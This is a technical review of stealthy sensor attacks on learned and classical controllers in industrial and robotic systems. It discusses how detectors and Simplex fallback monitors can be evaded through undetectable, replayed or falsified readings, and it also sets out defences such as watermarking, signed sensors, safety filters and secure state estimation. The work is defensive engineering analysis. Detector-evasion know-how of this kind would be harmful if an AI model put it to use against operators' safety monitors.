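The detector caught the ordinary adversary almost every time, but it flagged the hidden attacks no more often than it raised false alarms. On CartPole, where the controller balances a pole on a cart, the hidden attacks did almost as much damage as the ordinary one. On Hopper, the controller kept 71% of its reward under the fully undetectable attack. An optimised attack could do more damage, because Franzmeyer and colleagues built this one from a symmetry in the robot's starting position and did not optimise it. The fully undetectable attacks also had a larger budget than the nearly undetectable ones, which explains how one could do more damage on Pendulum.

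To carry out these attacks, an attacker needs an accurate model of the plant and control of every reading the detector sees. The nearly undetectable attacks were tuned to this detector's sensitivity, so a better detector might catch them.

People did no better than the software at spotting nearly undetectable attacks. Ten graduate students watched short videos of Pendulum and CartPole made from normal or altered readings, and marked any that seemed to show a different system from the one in an introductory video. They marked 34% of the normal videos, 32% of those with a nearly undetectable attack and 81% of those with an ordinary attack. Ten people are too few to rule out a modest ability to spot the nearly undetectable attacks, but the ordinary ones were much easier to see.

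### Measuring the harm possible without an alarm

Since hiding restricts the attacker, a defender can judge a detector by how much harm remains possible below its threshold. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, proposed this measure in 2016. They assume an attacker who knows the plant model, the test and its threshold, and who adapts to any change in them. The detection rate against such an attacker is always zero, so the usual comparison of detection rates with false-alarm rates is useless. They compare two other quantities for each threshold:

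- hidden harm = the largest deviation that an attacker can cause per unit of time without an alarm
- usability = the average time between false alarms in normal operation

Of two detectors with the same time between false alarms, the one that permits less hidden harm is better.

Suppose a water tank reports its level once a minute and a detector predicts each level from the last reported level and the known flows. If the detector tests each reading separately with a threshold of 5 millimetres, an attacker can add 5 millimetres of error every minute, or 300 in an hour, without being detected. CUSUM keeps a running total of the prediction errors, subtracting a fixed allowance at each step, so the hidden error after n steps can be at most the threshold plus n times the allowance. With a threshold of 10 millimetres and an allowance of 1, the attacker can hide at most 70 millimetres in an hour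 and needs nearly five hours to reach 300.

At the treatment testbed, a 300-millimetre error in the reported water level was enough to overflow a real tank, because the inlet valve closes when the reported level reaches 0.8 metres and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres. Urbina and colleagues tried 20 hidden attacks lasting about 40 minutes each. The single-reading test prevented an overflow only at thresholds so low that false alarms were very frequent. CUSUM prevented it with an average of about 170 minutes between false alarms, which is still more than eight a day. This estimate is rough because it comes from eight hours of normal operation, which would contain only about three false alarms.

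The quality of the plant model also affects how long a detector can delay damage. When the attacker targeted the acidity of the water, the most detailed of three models delayed damaging levels for over five minutes, compared with less than three for the others. None could prevent them indefinitely. An attacker who controls all the sensors and actuators can keep every residual at zero while driving the plant into any state, so no threshold limits the harm.

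For a learned controller, the size of the error in a reading is a poor measure of harm, because the controller may ignore a large error and overreact to a small one. Lost reward and the number of safety violations are better measures, and the defender can estimate them by training an adversary that is penalized for every alarm. On CartPole, the detector in the *Illusory Attacks* tests caught every ordinary attack, but attacks it missed still cut the reward from 500 to 11, so its detection rate greatly overstates the protection it gives.

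### Secret test signals

A replay works because old readings look normal. Under some stability conditions, a residual-based detector's alarm rate during a replay settles at its ordinary false-alarm rate, as *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) explains. Watermarking, the method behind the secret random signal that Parameshwaran and colleagues added to a robot arm's commands, gives the defender something to look for. *A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (2025) sets this out for a plant with one variable:

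y(t+1) = a · y(t) + b · [u(t) + e(t)] + w(t)

Here u is the controller's command, e is the secret signal and w is ordinary noise. Subtracting the known terms a · y(t) and b · u(t) leaves b · e(t) + w(t), which is correlated with the secret signal when the readings are live. If the readings are replayed, the remainder contains an old signal instead, and the correlation disappears.

The detector needs time to distinguish live readings from replayed ones. In the integrator loop, where a is 1 and b is 0.1, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the secret signal has a standard deviation of 0.1. Reliable detection, with a margin of three standard deviations on each side, then takes about 950 steps, or 95 seconds at ten steps per second. Doubling the signal cuts this to about 280 steps. But the signal also disturbs the plant, and doubling it raises the state variance it causes from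 4% to 16% of the variance caused by the noise. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) describes the same trade-off between easy detection and good control. Some designs reduce the disturbance by switching the signal on only periodically.

Detection depends on the attacker not knowing e(t). In the one-variable scheme, the actuator generates this signal itself and sends it to no other part of the system. An attacker who can read the actuator's actual output can add the plant's expected response to e(t) to the false readings, and readings from an imaginary plant will again pass the detector. Detection also requires the plant to respond measurably to the signal. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) also assumes, in its analysis of replay, that the plant is in a steady state, which excludes start-ups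 and sudden changes of load.

*Verifiable computations for dynamic encrypted control* (2026) proves a stronger result for a controller that runs in the cloud on encrypted data. If the test signals have secret frequencies and never repeat, the probability of an undetected replay is zero. The proof covers replayed control signals from the cloud, but not false sensor readings.

Watermarking is a weak defence against gradient-based attacks because these attacks make small changes to live readings, which leave most of the plant's response to the watermark e(t) in place, as with the robot arm's camera images.

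### Independent sensors and protected hardware

An extra sensor helps when the attacker cannot reach it. In the three-thermometer example, one accurate reading limited the hidden error to 0.67 °C. Urbina and colleagues found the same effect in data from a large American water utility. Predicting a signal together with a closely correlated one reduced the false change an attacker could hide, assuming the attacker controlled only one of the two. A single intrusion may compromise all three thermometers if they share a network link, so the protection depends on how many separate break-ins an attacker would need. A sensor of a different kind, such as a float switch that closes the inlet valve directly, can stop the tank from overflowing even when the level reported over the network is false.

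Protecting the hardware blocks the attacker's access, so the defence does not rely on recognising an attack by its effects. If each sensor signs its readings with a secret key, a device on the network cannot alter them without the receiver noticing, and a time stamp or counter in each message lets the receiver detect replayed readings. Franzmeyer and colleagues also call for protected observation channels, since software cannot detect an attack that leaves no statistical trace. Signing assumes that the keys stay secret and that the sensor measures correctly, so it does not protect against someone who holds a heat source next to a thermometer.

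Authentication also requires equipment that supports it. Erba and colleagues note that many industrial devices are decades old and have no means of authentication. Erba (2023) found in *Security Aspects of Anomaly Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems* that newer protocols are often impossible to deploy securely. An operator who can protect only a few sensors could use the hidden-harm measure to choose them, by calculating how much damage an attacker could still do without triggering an alarm after each one is secured.

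## Adding a classical controller

False readings that no detector catches still reach the network. A classical controller such as PID or MPC can limit the network's effect on the plant, because an engineer can calculate how the classical controller responds to an error of a given size. Hybrid controllers combine the two in several ways, each limiting something different.

| Design | What the design limits | What the guarantee requires |
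|---|---|---|
| Fixed blend of two commands | The network's share of the command | A known limit on the network's slope |
| Classical command plus a clipped learned correction | The size of the correction | A classical controller that can overcome a disturbance of that size |
| Network that only tunes PID gains | The range of each gain | A stable loop for every permitted sequence of gains |
| Switching to a verified fallback (Simplex) | The states in which the network may act | Accurate readings, an accurate plant model and enough time to react |
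| Safety filter | Each command that would be unsafe | Accurate readings, an accurate plant model and a safe alternative |

### Blending two commands

A fixed blend gives the network a weight w between 0 and 1:

u = (1 − w) · u_classical + w · u_learned

Suppose the classical command changes by at most 2 units per unit of input error and the learned command by at most 20. An attacker with budget ε can then move the blend by at most ε · [2(1 − w) + 20w]. The table gives this bound for ε = 0.1. Its last column treats the two controllers as linear, with gains of 2 and 20, and shows the effect on the unstable plant whose deviation grows by 10% per step without control.

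| Learned weight | Largest change in the command | Largest sustained deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 92% | 1.86 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 0% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Lowering the learned weight always reduces the change in the command, but the deviation is smallest near equal weights because the classical controller's gain of 2 corrects this plant slowly. The defender therefore has to choose the weight by its effect on the whole loop. The figures also depend on a reliable limit on the network's slope, such as a Lipschitz bound. If the slope reaches 200 somewhere, the command can change by 2.18 even with 10% learned weight.

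*A Hybrid End-to-End and Modular Control Architecture Toward Safe Vehicle Lateral Control* (Tatari, 2026) tested a blend of a learned controller, trained with the algorithm SAC, and a classical MPC controller on a simulated car at 15 metres per second. The typical (root-mean-square) distance from the path was 2.83 centimetres with MPC alone and 1.67 with SAC alone. Equal weights reduced it to 2.02 centimetres, which achieved 70% of SAC's improvement over MPC. A learned weight of about 92% gave 1.71.

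Tatari chose the 92% blend. The score used to compare weights included tracking error and steering effort but not safety, and it improved steadily as the learned weight rose. Tatari then stress-tested five trained networks from 25 starting positions each. SAC and the hybrid drove the car more than a metre off the path in the same 3 of the 125 runs, while PID and MPC never did.

All three failures began at the extreme corners of the range of starting positions used in training. The steering angle could reach 0.4 radians in either direction, so MPC, with 8% of the weight, could contribute only about 0.03 radians against a network steering fully the wrong way. With equal weights, the two would cancel out when steering at their limits in opposite directions, so MPC can outweigh the network in that case only if the network's weight is below one half. Tatari proposes lowering the network's weight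 when other signals show that conditions are unfamiliar, but did not test this.

Tatari also did not test any attacks. The experiments covered random disturbances to the car's motion, tyres 20% less stiff than in the model, and larger starting errors. Both controllers received the car's exact state. The study is still relevant to attacks, because an attacker who can push the network's command to its limit would create the same conflict as in the three failures.

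A blend can also fail when both controllers are sensible. If one steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, averaging their commands sends the vehicle straight at it. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) note this kind of cancellation in designs that gradually shift weight towards the classical controller near a safety limit, and they consider such designs hard to prove safe.

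### Limiting the network's correction

A clipped correction keeps the classical command whole and lets the network adjust it by at most m:

u = u_classical + clip(u_learned, −m, m)

False readings can shift the learned part only from one end of this range to the other, however steep the network is. With m = 0.3, a classical slope of 2 and ε = 0.1, the whole command moves by at most 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. On the same unstable plant, the deviation eventually stays within 2ε + m, or 0.5. This limit is looser than the 0.11 for equal weights, but it holds even if an attacker controls the network completely. However, the network can't provide a correction larger than m, even where the plant needs one.

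*Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) applies the idea to aircraft. Sliding-mode control uses strong feedback to drive the state onto a chosen surface in state space and hold it there. The proof of stability relies on this feedback, while the learned policy supplies most of the manoeuvring command within enforced limits. The proof covers disturbances that act through the aircraft's control surfaces, including bad commands from the network. But a false reading also shifts the surface that the sliding-mode controller aims for, and the proof doesn't cover that.

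### Letting the network tune PID gains

In another design, the network only adjusts the gains of a PID controller within fixed bounds, and the PID controller computes the command. If the proportional gain must stay between 1 and 4 and the measured error is e, the proportional part of the command lies between e and 4e. An attacker who controls the network therefore has little influence near the setpoint, where e is small, and more influence far from it.

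*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry* (Fabisch, Laux and colleagues, 2026) compared this design with a learned correction added to the PID command. The network could scale each gain by up to 6 decibels either way, from about half to about double. In simulation, the best hybrid controllers followed the required angle of attack more closely than PID alone and performed better under changes in the spacecraft's mass, inertia and flap response. Fabisch and colleagues argue that a supervisor can explicitly limit the learned part's authority, but they did not test attacks on the spacecraft's sensors.

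Bounding the gains is safe only if the loop is stable for every gain within the bounds. On the unstable plant, a gain of 2 is stable, but if it is halved, the loop never corrects a deviation, and a constant false reading makes the state drift without limit. For most plants, checking each gain separately is not enough, because switching rapidly between gains that are each stable on their own can make the loop unstable.

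In *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, Garcés, Rojas and colleagues (2026) tested learned tuning of PID and MPC controllers under simulated cyber-attacks. One network adjusted the PID gains at every step, and another adjusted how strongly MPC penalised tracking errors and abrupt actions. The attacks added a growing offset or strong random noise to the readings, or froze the last reading. Tuned MPC had the smallest deviations. Tuned PID was also accurate but reacted more sharply around the attacks. Two comparison methods, adaptive control and a Koopman controller, deviated more, especially when readings drifted or froze.

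These attacks did not use the network's gradient, and the plant was a simulated first-order process, which is about the easiest kind to stabilise. Garcés and colleagues leave a proof of stability to future work. One of their resilience scores is misleading. It is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error after recovery to the squared error before the attack, with negative results set to zero. A controller that returns exactly to its earlier accuracy therefore scores 0, the same as one that never recovers, and a controller that was inaccurate before the attack can score close to 1.

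### Switching to a verified fallback

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha pioneered, lets the network act only while a simpler controller could still rescue the plant. It works in four steps:

1. Before deployment, an engineer calculates the region of states from which the fallback can bring the plant back without breaking a safety limit.
2. In each control period, a monitor predicts where the network's proposed action would take the plant before the fallback could take over.
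3. If the predicted state lies inside the region, the network's action goes to the actuators. Otherwise the fallback takes control.
4. The network regains control once the plant is well inside the region or after a fixed waiting time.

Suppose the actuator of the unstable plant can push with at most 5 units, which moves the state by 0.5 per step. At a deviation of 5, the plant's own growth is also 0.5 per step, so the fallback can recover only from deviations below 5. The network could push the plant from 4.09 to 5 in one step, so if the fallback needs one step to take over, the monitor must switch to it before the deviation reaches 4.09. With a reaction time of two steps, the limit falls to 3.26, and with five steps it falls to 1.21, which rules out most of the network's operating range.

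*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) states what a safety proof requires. Every action that passes the check must be safe, and the plant must start in a set of states where the safety layer always has a safe action that keeps the plant in that set. Both requirements must hold under the plant's actual operating conditions. In the paper's design for self-driving cars, the safety layer also tells the network which limits an action broke so that the network can revise it, and the fallback takes over only if the revised action fails as well. The proof still holds because the revised action has to pass the same check.

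The integral term of a PID fallback can wind up while the network drives the plant, so the designer needs to reset it or make it track the network's commands before each switch.

Some switches between learned and classical controllers use an unverified monitor. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (2026) uses a learned supervisor to decide when to hand control from the learned policy to a classical fallback. Like any other learned detector, this supervisor is vulnerable to adversarial inputs.

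### What Simplex cost a delivery robot

In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) built a Simplex controller for a wheeled robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. The fallback used pure pursuit, which steers towards a point a fixed distance ahead on the path. To find its recovery region, they ran nearly 1.2 million simulations from different positions and headings. When the fallback took over within this region, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 metres from the path. The robot can move 0.05 metres in one control period, so they lowered the switching limit to 0.631 metres. The slowest recovery took 12.45 seconds, so they used that as the waiting time before the network could resume control.

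The table shows averages and extremes from 30 simulated runs per controller on a square track. Training for the undertrained network was stopped early to provoke unsafe actions.

| Controller | Average speed (m/s) | Largest deviation (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.730 | 1.375 |
| Trained network with Simplex | 0.492 | 0.708 |
| Undertrained network | 0.805 | 2.753 |
| Undertrained network with Simplex | 0.500 | 0.936 |
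| Fallback alone | 0.490 | 0.539 |
| Regulated pure pursuit | 0.949 | 0.734 |

Simplex kept both networks within the limit, but the robot drove no faster than with the fallback alone and strayed further. At half a metre per second, the robot covers about 6 metres during the 12.45-second wait. That is most of one side of the track, so the network had little time in control before the next corner. Regulated pure pursuit, a better classical controller, was nearly twice as fast and also stayed within the limit. On a gently curving track, however, the trained network with Simplex was faster than the fallback, averaging 0.543 metres per second compared with 0.498.

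The deviation of 0.936 metres was also larger than the 0.681 metres found in the preparatory simulations, which used random paths without such sharp corners. The calculated region was wrong, but the robot stayed safe because the original limit left a generous margin.

### Prediction time on real hardware

Jäger and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulations with a mathematical proof of the recovery region and tested the controller on a real robot. They used two versions of the fallback, separately and together, and let the network resume as soon as the robot entered a small inner region instead of after a fixed wait. In simulations that matched the model used in the proof, they reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds. Predicting one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead kept the robot within 1 metre of the path in every run.

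On the real robot, the same prediction time failed badly. The table combines results for all fallback versions on circular tracks with injected faults.

| Prediction time (s) | Fallback activations | Breaches of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 48 | 27 | 11.44 |
| 0.25 | 58 | 36 | 2.31 |
| 0.50 | 129 | 3 | 1.11 |
| 0.75 | 70 | 0 | 0.68 |

The model in the proof left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. Predicting further ahead compensated for these effects, but the researchers found the right prediction time by trial, so the proof no longer guarantees the result. In a final test, a neural network trained to imitate a human driver steered the robot around an urban track three times with a prediction time of 0.6 seconds. The robot never strayed more than 0.42 metres, and, excluding the start and finish, the fallback never controlled it for more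 than 1.05 seconds at a time.

Over 81,749 decisions, the monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, a small part of the 50-millisecond control period. These are measured times, and guaranteeing that the monitor always finishes within the period would require a proven upper limit on its running time. Certifying one fallback before deployment took much longer, about 100 minutes on a laptop, even though the model of the robot's tracking error had only two variables.

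Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, ran the neural network and the safety functions in separate virtual machines on one computer, so that a break-in on the neural network's side could not reach the fallback controller. On a real inverted pendulum, the monitor computed a single number from the state, with 1 marking the edge of the recovery region. The fallback took over when this number reached 1 and handed back control when it fell below 0.1. The gap between the two thresholds prevents rapid switching between controllers. The monitor also checked that the neural network's output arrived on time.

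The full exchange with the network took up to 3.976 milliseconds of a 4-millisecond period, leaving as little as 24 microseconds. To save time, Nesti and colleagues tested the current state instead of a predicted one. They acknowledge that the proof requires the predicted state, though no failure occurred in their experiments.

On a rover, Nesti and colleagues' safety layer lowered the speed limit near obstacles and triggered an emergency stop within 100 milliseconds when a cardboard box landed in front of it. At its top speed of 3 metres per second, the rover can travel 0.3 metres before it begins to brake. In a simulated attack, they doubled the network's output, and the speed limits still kept the rover clear of the walls. This shows that the safety layer can limit the effect of a bad command, but the attack did not alter the sensor readings, which the safety layer also needs.

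### Changing only unsafe commands

A safety filter leaves safe commands alone and changes an unsafe one as little as possible. One common test uses a control barrier function h(s), which is positive in safe states and zero at the safety limit. The filter allows an action only if

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(current state)

where γ lies between 0 and 1. If h is a robot's distance from a wall, the robot is 2 metres away and γ is 0.1, the robot may move at most 0.2 metres closer in the next step and 0.18 in the one after. If the network asks for 0.5 metres, the filter cuts the movement to 0.2. A robot that obeys this rule never reaches the wall.

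The rule guarantees only that the measured distance stays safe. If the sensor overstates the distance by 0.3 metres, the robot can hit the wall while the reading still passes the filter's check. Subtracting an upper bound on the sensor error from each reading restores the guarantee, provided the attacker cannot push the error past that bound.

*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) tested this kind of worst-case correction on simulated air traffic with about 65 small drones per run. The drones followed fixed routes, and every second a learned policy chose whether each one should slow down, hold its speed or speed up. False satellite navigation data could shift positions by up to 60 metres and speeds by up to 2 metres per second, making drones look further apart and less likely to collide. Passing within 100 metres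 of another drone counted as a near-collision.

Both of their filters calculated the most dangerous arrangement of drones consistent with the readings. The action filter applied the barrier test to that arrangement and chose the permitted action closest to the policy's choice. If no action passed, it chose the one that came closest to passing. The observation filter instead gave that arrangement to the policy as input and used the action the policy then chose.

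Filtering the actions made almost no difference to safety, while filtering the observations cut near-collisions by 90%. Zongo and Wei attribute this to the action filter overriding the policy's learned skill at avoiding conflicts. The filter's short look-ahead probably mattered too. One action changes a drone's position by only about 2.6 metres after a second, so by the time the barrier test fails, it may be too late for any of the three actions to help. The result is weak evidence against filters that plan further ahead. The attacker also followed a simple rule for hiding danger and did not use the policy's gradient.

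Filters also have practical problems. Near a safety limit, small changes in the state can switch the correction on and off rapidly, which wears out actuators. Jäger and colleagues (2026) also warn that a filter may find no permitted action, or may not find one in time when the plant's equations are complicated. A filter that plans several steps ahead with MPC can avoid some situations where no action is permitted. Tatari describes such a filter as the next step beyond the SAC and MPC blend.

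### A learned shield on 20 controllers

*Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) tested a shield on 20 learned controllers for walking robots, a fighter jet, a helicopter, a pendulum and lines of cars. Like Simplex, the shield switches to a backup controller when a detector classifies the state as dangerous. Both the detector and the backup were learned, so neither came with a proof. The shield prevented 82.6% to 100% of the failures the attacks would otherwise have caused, and average reward changed by only about 6%.

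These figures are for attacks aimed at the original controller. Xiong and colleagues also ran new attacks on the shielded controllers and measured how many fewer dangerous states the search found.

| Controller | Original attacks stopped | Reduction in dangerous states under a new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (PPO) | 97.8% | 28.0% |
| Humanoid (PPO) | 91.9% | 22.9% |
| Ant (A2C) | 82.6% | 66.2% |
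| Ant (SAC) | 96.0% | 94.0% |
| F-16 (PPO) | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| Pendulum (DDPG) | 100% | 100% |

On Hopper and Humanoid, most of the apparent protection disappeared when the search targeted the shielded controller. The second column of percentages is more useful to a defender, because a determined attacker would also target the shielded controller.

The experiment provides only partial evidence about false readings. The attack changed the plant's true state and the controller then received accurate readings of it, so the detector had correct information about the danger. The search also used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each trial based on the results of earlier ones and needs no gradients. It was weak in absolute terms, with between 0.3% and 15% of its trials against the undefended controllers leading to a failure. Xiong and colleagues state that their method gives no verifiable guarantee,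 partly because there are some states from which no controller can rescue the plant.

### Does classical mean robust?

Classical controllers follow false readings too, but an engineer can usually calculate their response, which can still be large. For example, suppose a PID controller has a proportional gain of 2 and a derivative gain of 0.1, and samples every 0.01 seconds. An error of 0.1 in the reading changes the proportional term by 0.2. If the attacker switches the error from −0.1 to +0.1 between two samples, the derivative term changes by 0.1 × 0.2 / 0.01 = 2.0, as much as the steep network in the blending example. Engineers normally smooth the derivative term, which reduces this effect but adds delay.

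A direct comparison on a simulated aircraft also found no advantage for the classical controller. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* compared a learned controller with a classical one in 1,000 trials. When an adversary chose the errors in the aerodynamic model, the classical controller's average largest path error was 12.12 metres, up from 9.90 with random errors. The learned controller's rose from 6.50 to 8.02 metres. Both increases were just under a quarter, and the learned controller remained more accurate. However, it had trained against such an adversary, and both controllers received true readings.

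The proofs behind classical controllers hold only while errors stay within an assumed size. The bound for the integrator loop, for example, grows with ε, so if the attacker can falsify the reading by 5, the proof only guarantees that the deviation stays within 5. A classical controller is therefore a useful addition when its gain is moderate, its assumptions match the threat model, and the network's authority is small enough for it to overcome. These studies did not test any of their hybrid controllers against gradient-based attacks on sensor readings, so how much protection they add against such attacks is still unknown.

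## Protecting the measurements that the fallback relies on

A fallback controller protects the plant only if the monitor switches to it in time, and the monitor often reads the same sensors as the network. On the unstable plant from the Simplex example, the monitor has to switch before the deviation reaches 4.09. If the reading is 1.0 too low, the monitor may not switch until the true deviation is 5.09, but the fallback can recover only from deviations below 5. A reading that is 1.0 too high makes the monitor switch at 3.09, interrupting the plant when it is in no danger.

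Safety filters have the same weakness. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) points out that an attack on the sensors can evade an anomaly detector and deactivate a filter that relies on a state estimate. The paper derives limits on the estimation error under such attacks, so a designer can check before deployment whether the filter's safety margin is large enough.

### Outvoting a false sensor

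Suppose three sensors measure the same quantity and read 10.0, 10.1 and 14.0, and accurate sensors are within 0.1 of the truth. If at most one sensor is false, it must be the one reading 14.0, because if that reading were accurate, the other two would both be false. The true value then lies between 10.0 and 10.1. If two sensors may be false, the true value could also be about 14, and the attacker could have made the other two agree. No software can rule this out from these readings alone, but adding two accurate sensors would resolve the ambiguity.

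Secure state estimation means recovering the true state of a plant when some readings are false. It is harder when the sensors measure different things. For example, a cart's speed can be calculated from its position readings, but its position can't be calculated from speed readings alone because they don't show where it started. Engineers call a state observable if a few successive readings and the known commands determine it. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) calls a system s-sparse observable if its state stays observable after any s sensors are removed.

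*On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (Mao, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) states that, in a linear system without noise where up to q sensors may be false, the state can be recovered if and only if it stays observable after any 2q sensors are removed. The number is 2q rather than q because the defender doesn't know which sensors are false, and the attacker can exploit this.

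Two different states of the plant may produce the same readings on all but 2q sensors. When the plant is in the first state, an attacker who controls q of those 2q sensors can make them report what they would read in the second. The readings then fit the first state if the attacker's q sensors are false, and the second state if the other q are false. Both explanations require q false sensors, so no algorithm can tell which is correct.

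If the condition holds, any two explanations that each assume at most q corrupted sensors must give the same state. At least all but 2q sensors are accurate under both explanations, and those sensors are enough to determine the state. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) proves the same condition for a class of nonlinear systems. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) notes that the condition cannot hold once the attacker controls half of the sensors.

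A cart with two position sensors and two speed sensors fails the test for q = 1, because removing both position sensors leaves its position unknown. If the position sensors read 3 metres and 5 metres, there is no way to tell which is right. But the cart's speed can still be determined after any two sensors are removed. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) shows that a controller can use this kind of partial knowledge to enforce a speed limit on a simulated vehicle with two copies of each position and speed sensor, even if an attacker controls any one sensor.

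### What a Simplex monitor needs to know

Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, applies this reasoning to a monitor that switches between a learned controller and a verified fallback. In the paper's example, the learned controller balances the load on a mobile network's cells, the areas that its base stations serve. The state is each cell's deviation from its target load, and a deviation of 1 counts as overload. The attacker can report any values on up to q measurement channels and can also influence the learned controller. The main theorem assumes that:

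- the readings have no noise and the fallback takes over without delay;
- the attacker controls the same channels throughout;
- the monitor interrupts the learned controller only after the state has left a trigger region, which lies inside the region from which the fallback can recover;
- the learned controller can drive the plant into the states that the attacker wants to hide.

Under these assumptions, the monitor can keep the plant safe against every attack on q channels if and only if the *safety-relevant quantity* can still be recovered after any 2q channels are removed. The rule about interruptions is essential because without it, a monitor could keep the plant safe by always running the fallback, without reading any sensor.

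If the condition holds, every state that fits the readings gives the same value for the safety-relevant quantity, so the monitor can determine when to switch and the usual Simplex argument applies. To prove the converse, Al-Eryani constructs an attack. The table illustrates the attack for six cells in a ring, each with one load reading derived from handsets. Cells 1 and 4 also have trusted counters inside the base station, and both counters read 0.

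| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True deviation | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Handset reading under attack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.2 | −1.2 |

Cells 2 and 3 are overloaded, and the attacker has falsified their readings. The same readings could also come from a network in which every cell is on target and the attacker has falsified the readings from cells 5 and 6. A monitor that interrupts only outside the trigger region cannot act, because the plant may still be at its target. Waiting for more readings doesn't help, because load spreads equally to both neighbours in this model. The pattern therefore keeps its shape as it grows, and the two counters stay at 0.

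The monitor needs only enough information to decide whether the plant is safe. In the table, the deviations add up to zero under both explanations, so a monitor that protects only the *total* load does not have to choose between them. Al-Eryani calculated how many false channels the six-cell network tolerates under different safety conditions:

| What must stay within its limit | False channels tolerated |
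|---|---|
| All six cells | 1 |
| One particular cell | 2 |
| Two cells on opposite sides | 2 |
| Three neighbouring or three alternating cells | 1 |
| Total load | 3 |

The higher numbers come with weaker guarantees. For example, a guarantee on the total load would allow the overload in cells 2 and 3. The change is worthwhile only if the narrower condition covers everything that could cause real harm.

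In calculations for 32 networks of different shapes, switching to a condition on total load raised the number of tolerated channels in 78% of them. It never helped when the cells formed a one-way chain.

### Why three trusted counters changed the result

Trusted measurements helped more. With two counters on opposite sides of the ring, the network tolerated one false channel. With three counters, it tolerated false data on all six handset channels, because the counters alone determine the whole state and the monitor can ignore the handsets.

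This result depends on the attacker being unable to falsify the counters. If the attacker could falsify any channels, including the counters, the version with three counters would tolerate only two false channels.

The number of counters needed also depends on where they are. A search in the same paper found that two counters are enough if they are well placed. On this ring, they should be in neighbouring cells. The hidden pattern in the table is zero in cells 1 and 4, so counters there would miss it, but no pattern that keeps its shape is zero in two neighbouring cells. Spacing the counters evenly was worse here.

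### How far the result applies to robots and plants

The figures come from calculations and simulations on a small linear model, and Al-Eryani presents the mechanisms, but not the numbers, as general. The argument about two indistinguishable states applies to any plant, whether its controller is learned or classical. The "if and only if" is harder to extend, because a walking robot's dynamics change whenever a foot touches the ground and real sensors are noisy. An attacker who switches between channels can also defeat some designs that withstand the falsification of a fixed set of channels.

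Real plants can also be harder to attack than the theorem suggests. When Al-Eryani gave the attacker a model with a 1% error, the hidden pattern leaked into other channels clearly enough to be detected in 92% of trials. With a 0.5% error, it was detected in 76%. The attacker must also be able to bring about the hidden state, which the learned controller could not reach with only one or two actuators on the six-cell ring. A factory or robot operator should therefore repeat the calculation for their own plant and treat "three trusted counters" as an example.

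### Missing danger or interrupting safe operation

When the condition fails, some readings have both a safe and a dangerous explanation. A monitor that picks one explanation may miss the danger, but one that switches to the fallback whenever the explanations differ will interrupt safe operation.

A better rule is to list every state that fits the readings and switch to the fallback as soon as any listed state leaves the trigger region. If the attacker controls no more than q channels and the noise stays within its assumed limit, the list always includes the true state, so the monitor cannot miss a dangerous state even when the 2q condition fails. The learned controller can continue while every listed state is inside the region.

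Al-Eryani compared monitors in a noise-free simulation where an uncontrolled deviation could grow by 48% per step. The safety limit was 1.

| Monitor | Largest deviation | Fallback takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the explanation that suits the attacker | 52.9 | Never |
| Uses an ordinary least-squares estimate | 0.770 | Step 14 |
| Switches when explanations differ | 0.228 | Step 5 |
| Switches when any explanation is dangerous | 0.580 | Step 13 |
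| Same rule, with an out-of-date estimate | 18.5 | Step 18 |

The least-squares monitor also kept the plant safe, and let the learned controller run one step longer than the recommended rule did. But this was a single attack, and least squares has no guarantee against others.

An attacker can still force needless fallback. If every cell in the ring were on target and the attacker falsified the readings from cells 5 and 6, the monitor would receive exactly the readings in the table. It would have to switch to the fallback because cells 2 and 3 might be overloaded. No monitor limited to these channels can avoid both needless switches and missed overloads.

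The harm an attacker can do by forcing a system into its fallback depends on what the fallback does. The delivery robot in the Simplex experiments would run about a third slower if an attacker kept it in fallback. If the fallback shuts down a production line, an attacker who can trigger it can stop production at will. An operator should know how long the plant can run on its fallback and what that costs.

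### A safe command for every possible state

A safety filter can apply the same rule without switching controllers by allowing only commands that are safe for every state on the list. Tan and colleagues (2024) simulated this with three of the vehicle's eight sensors under attack. Four states fitted the readings, and the filter kept all four possible paths inside the permitted square.

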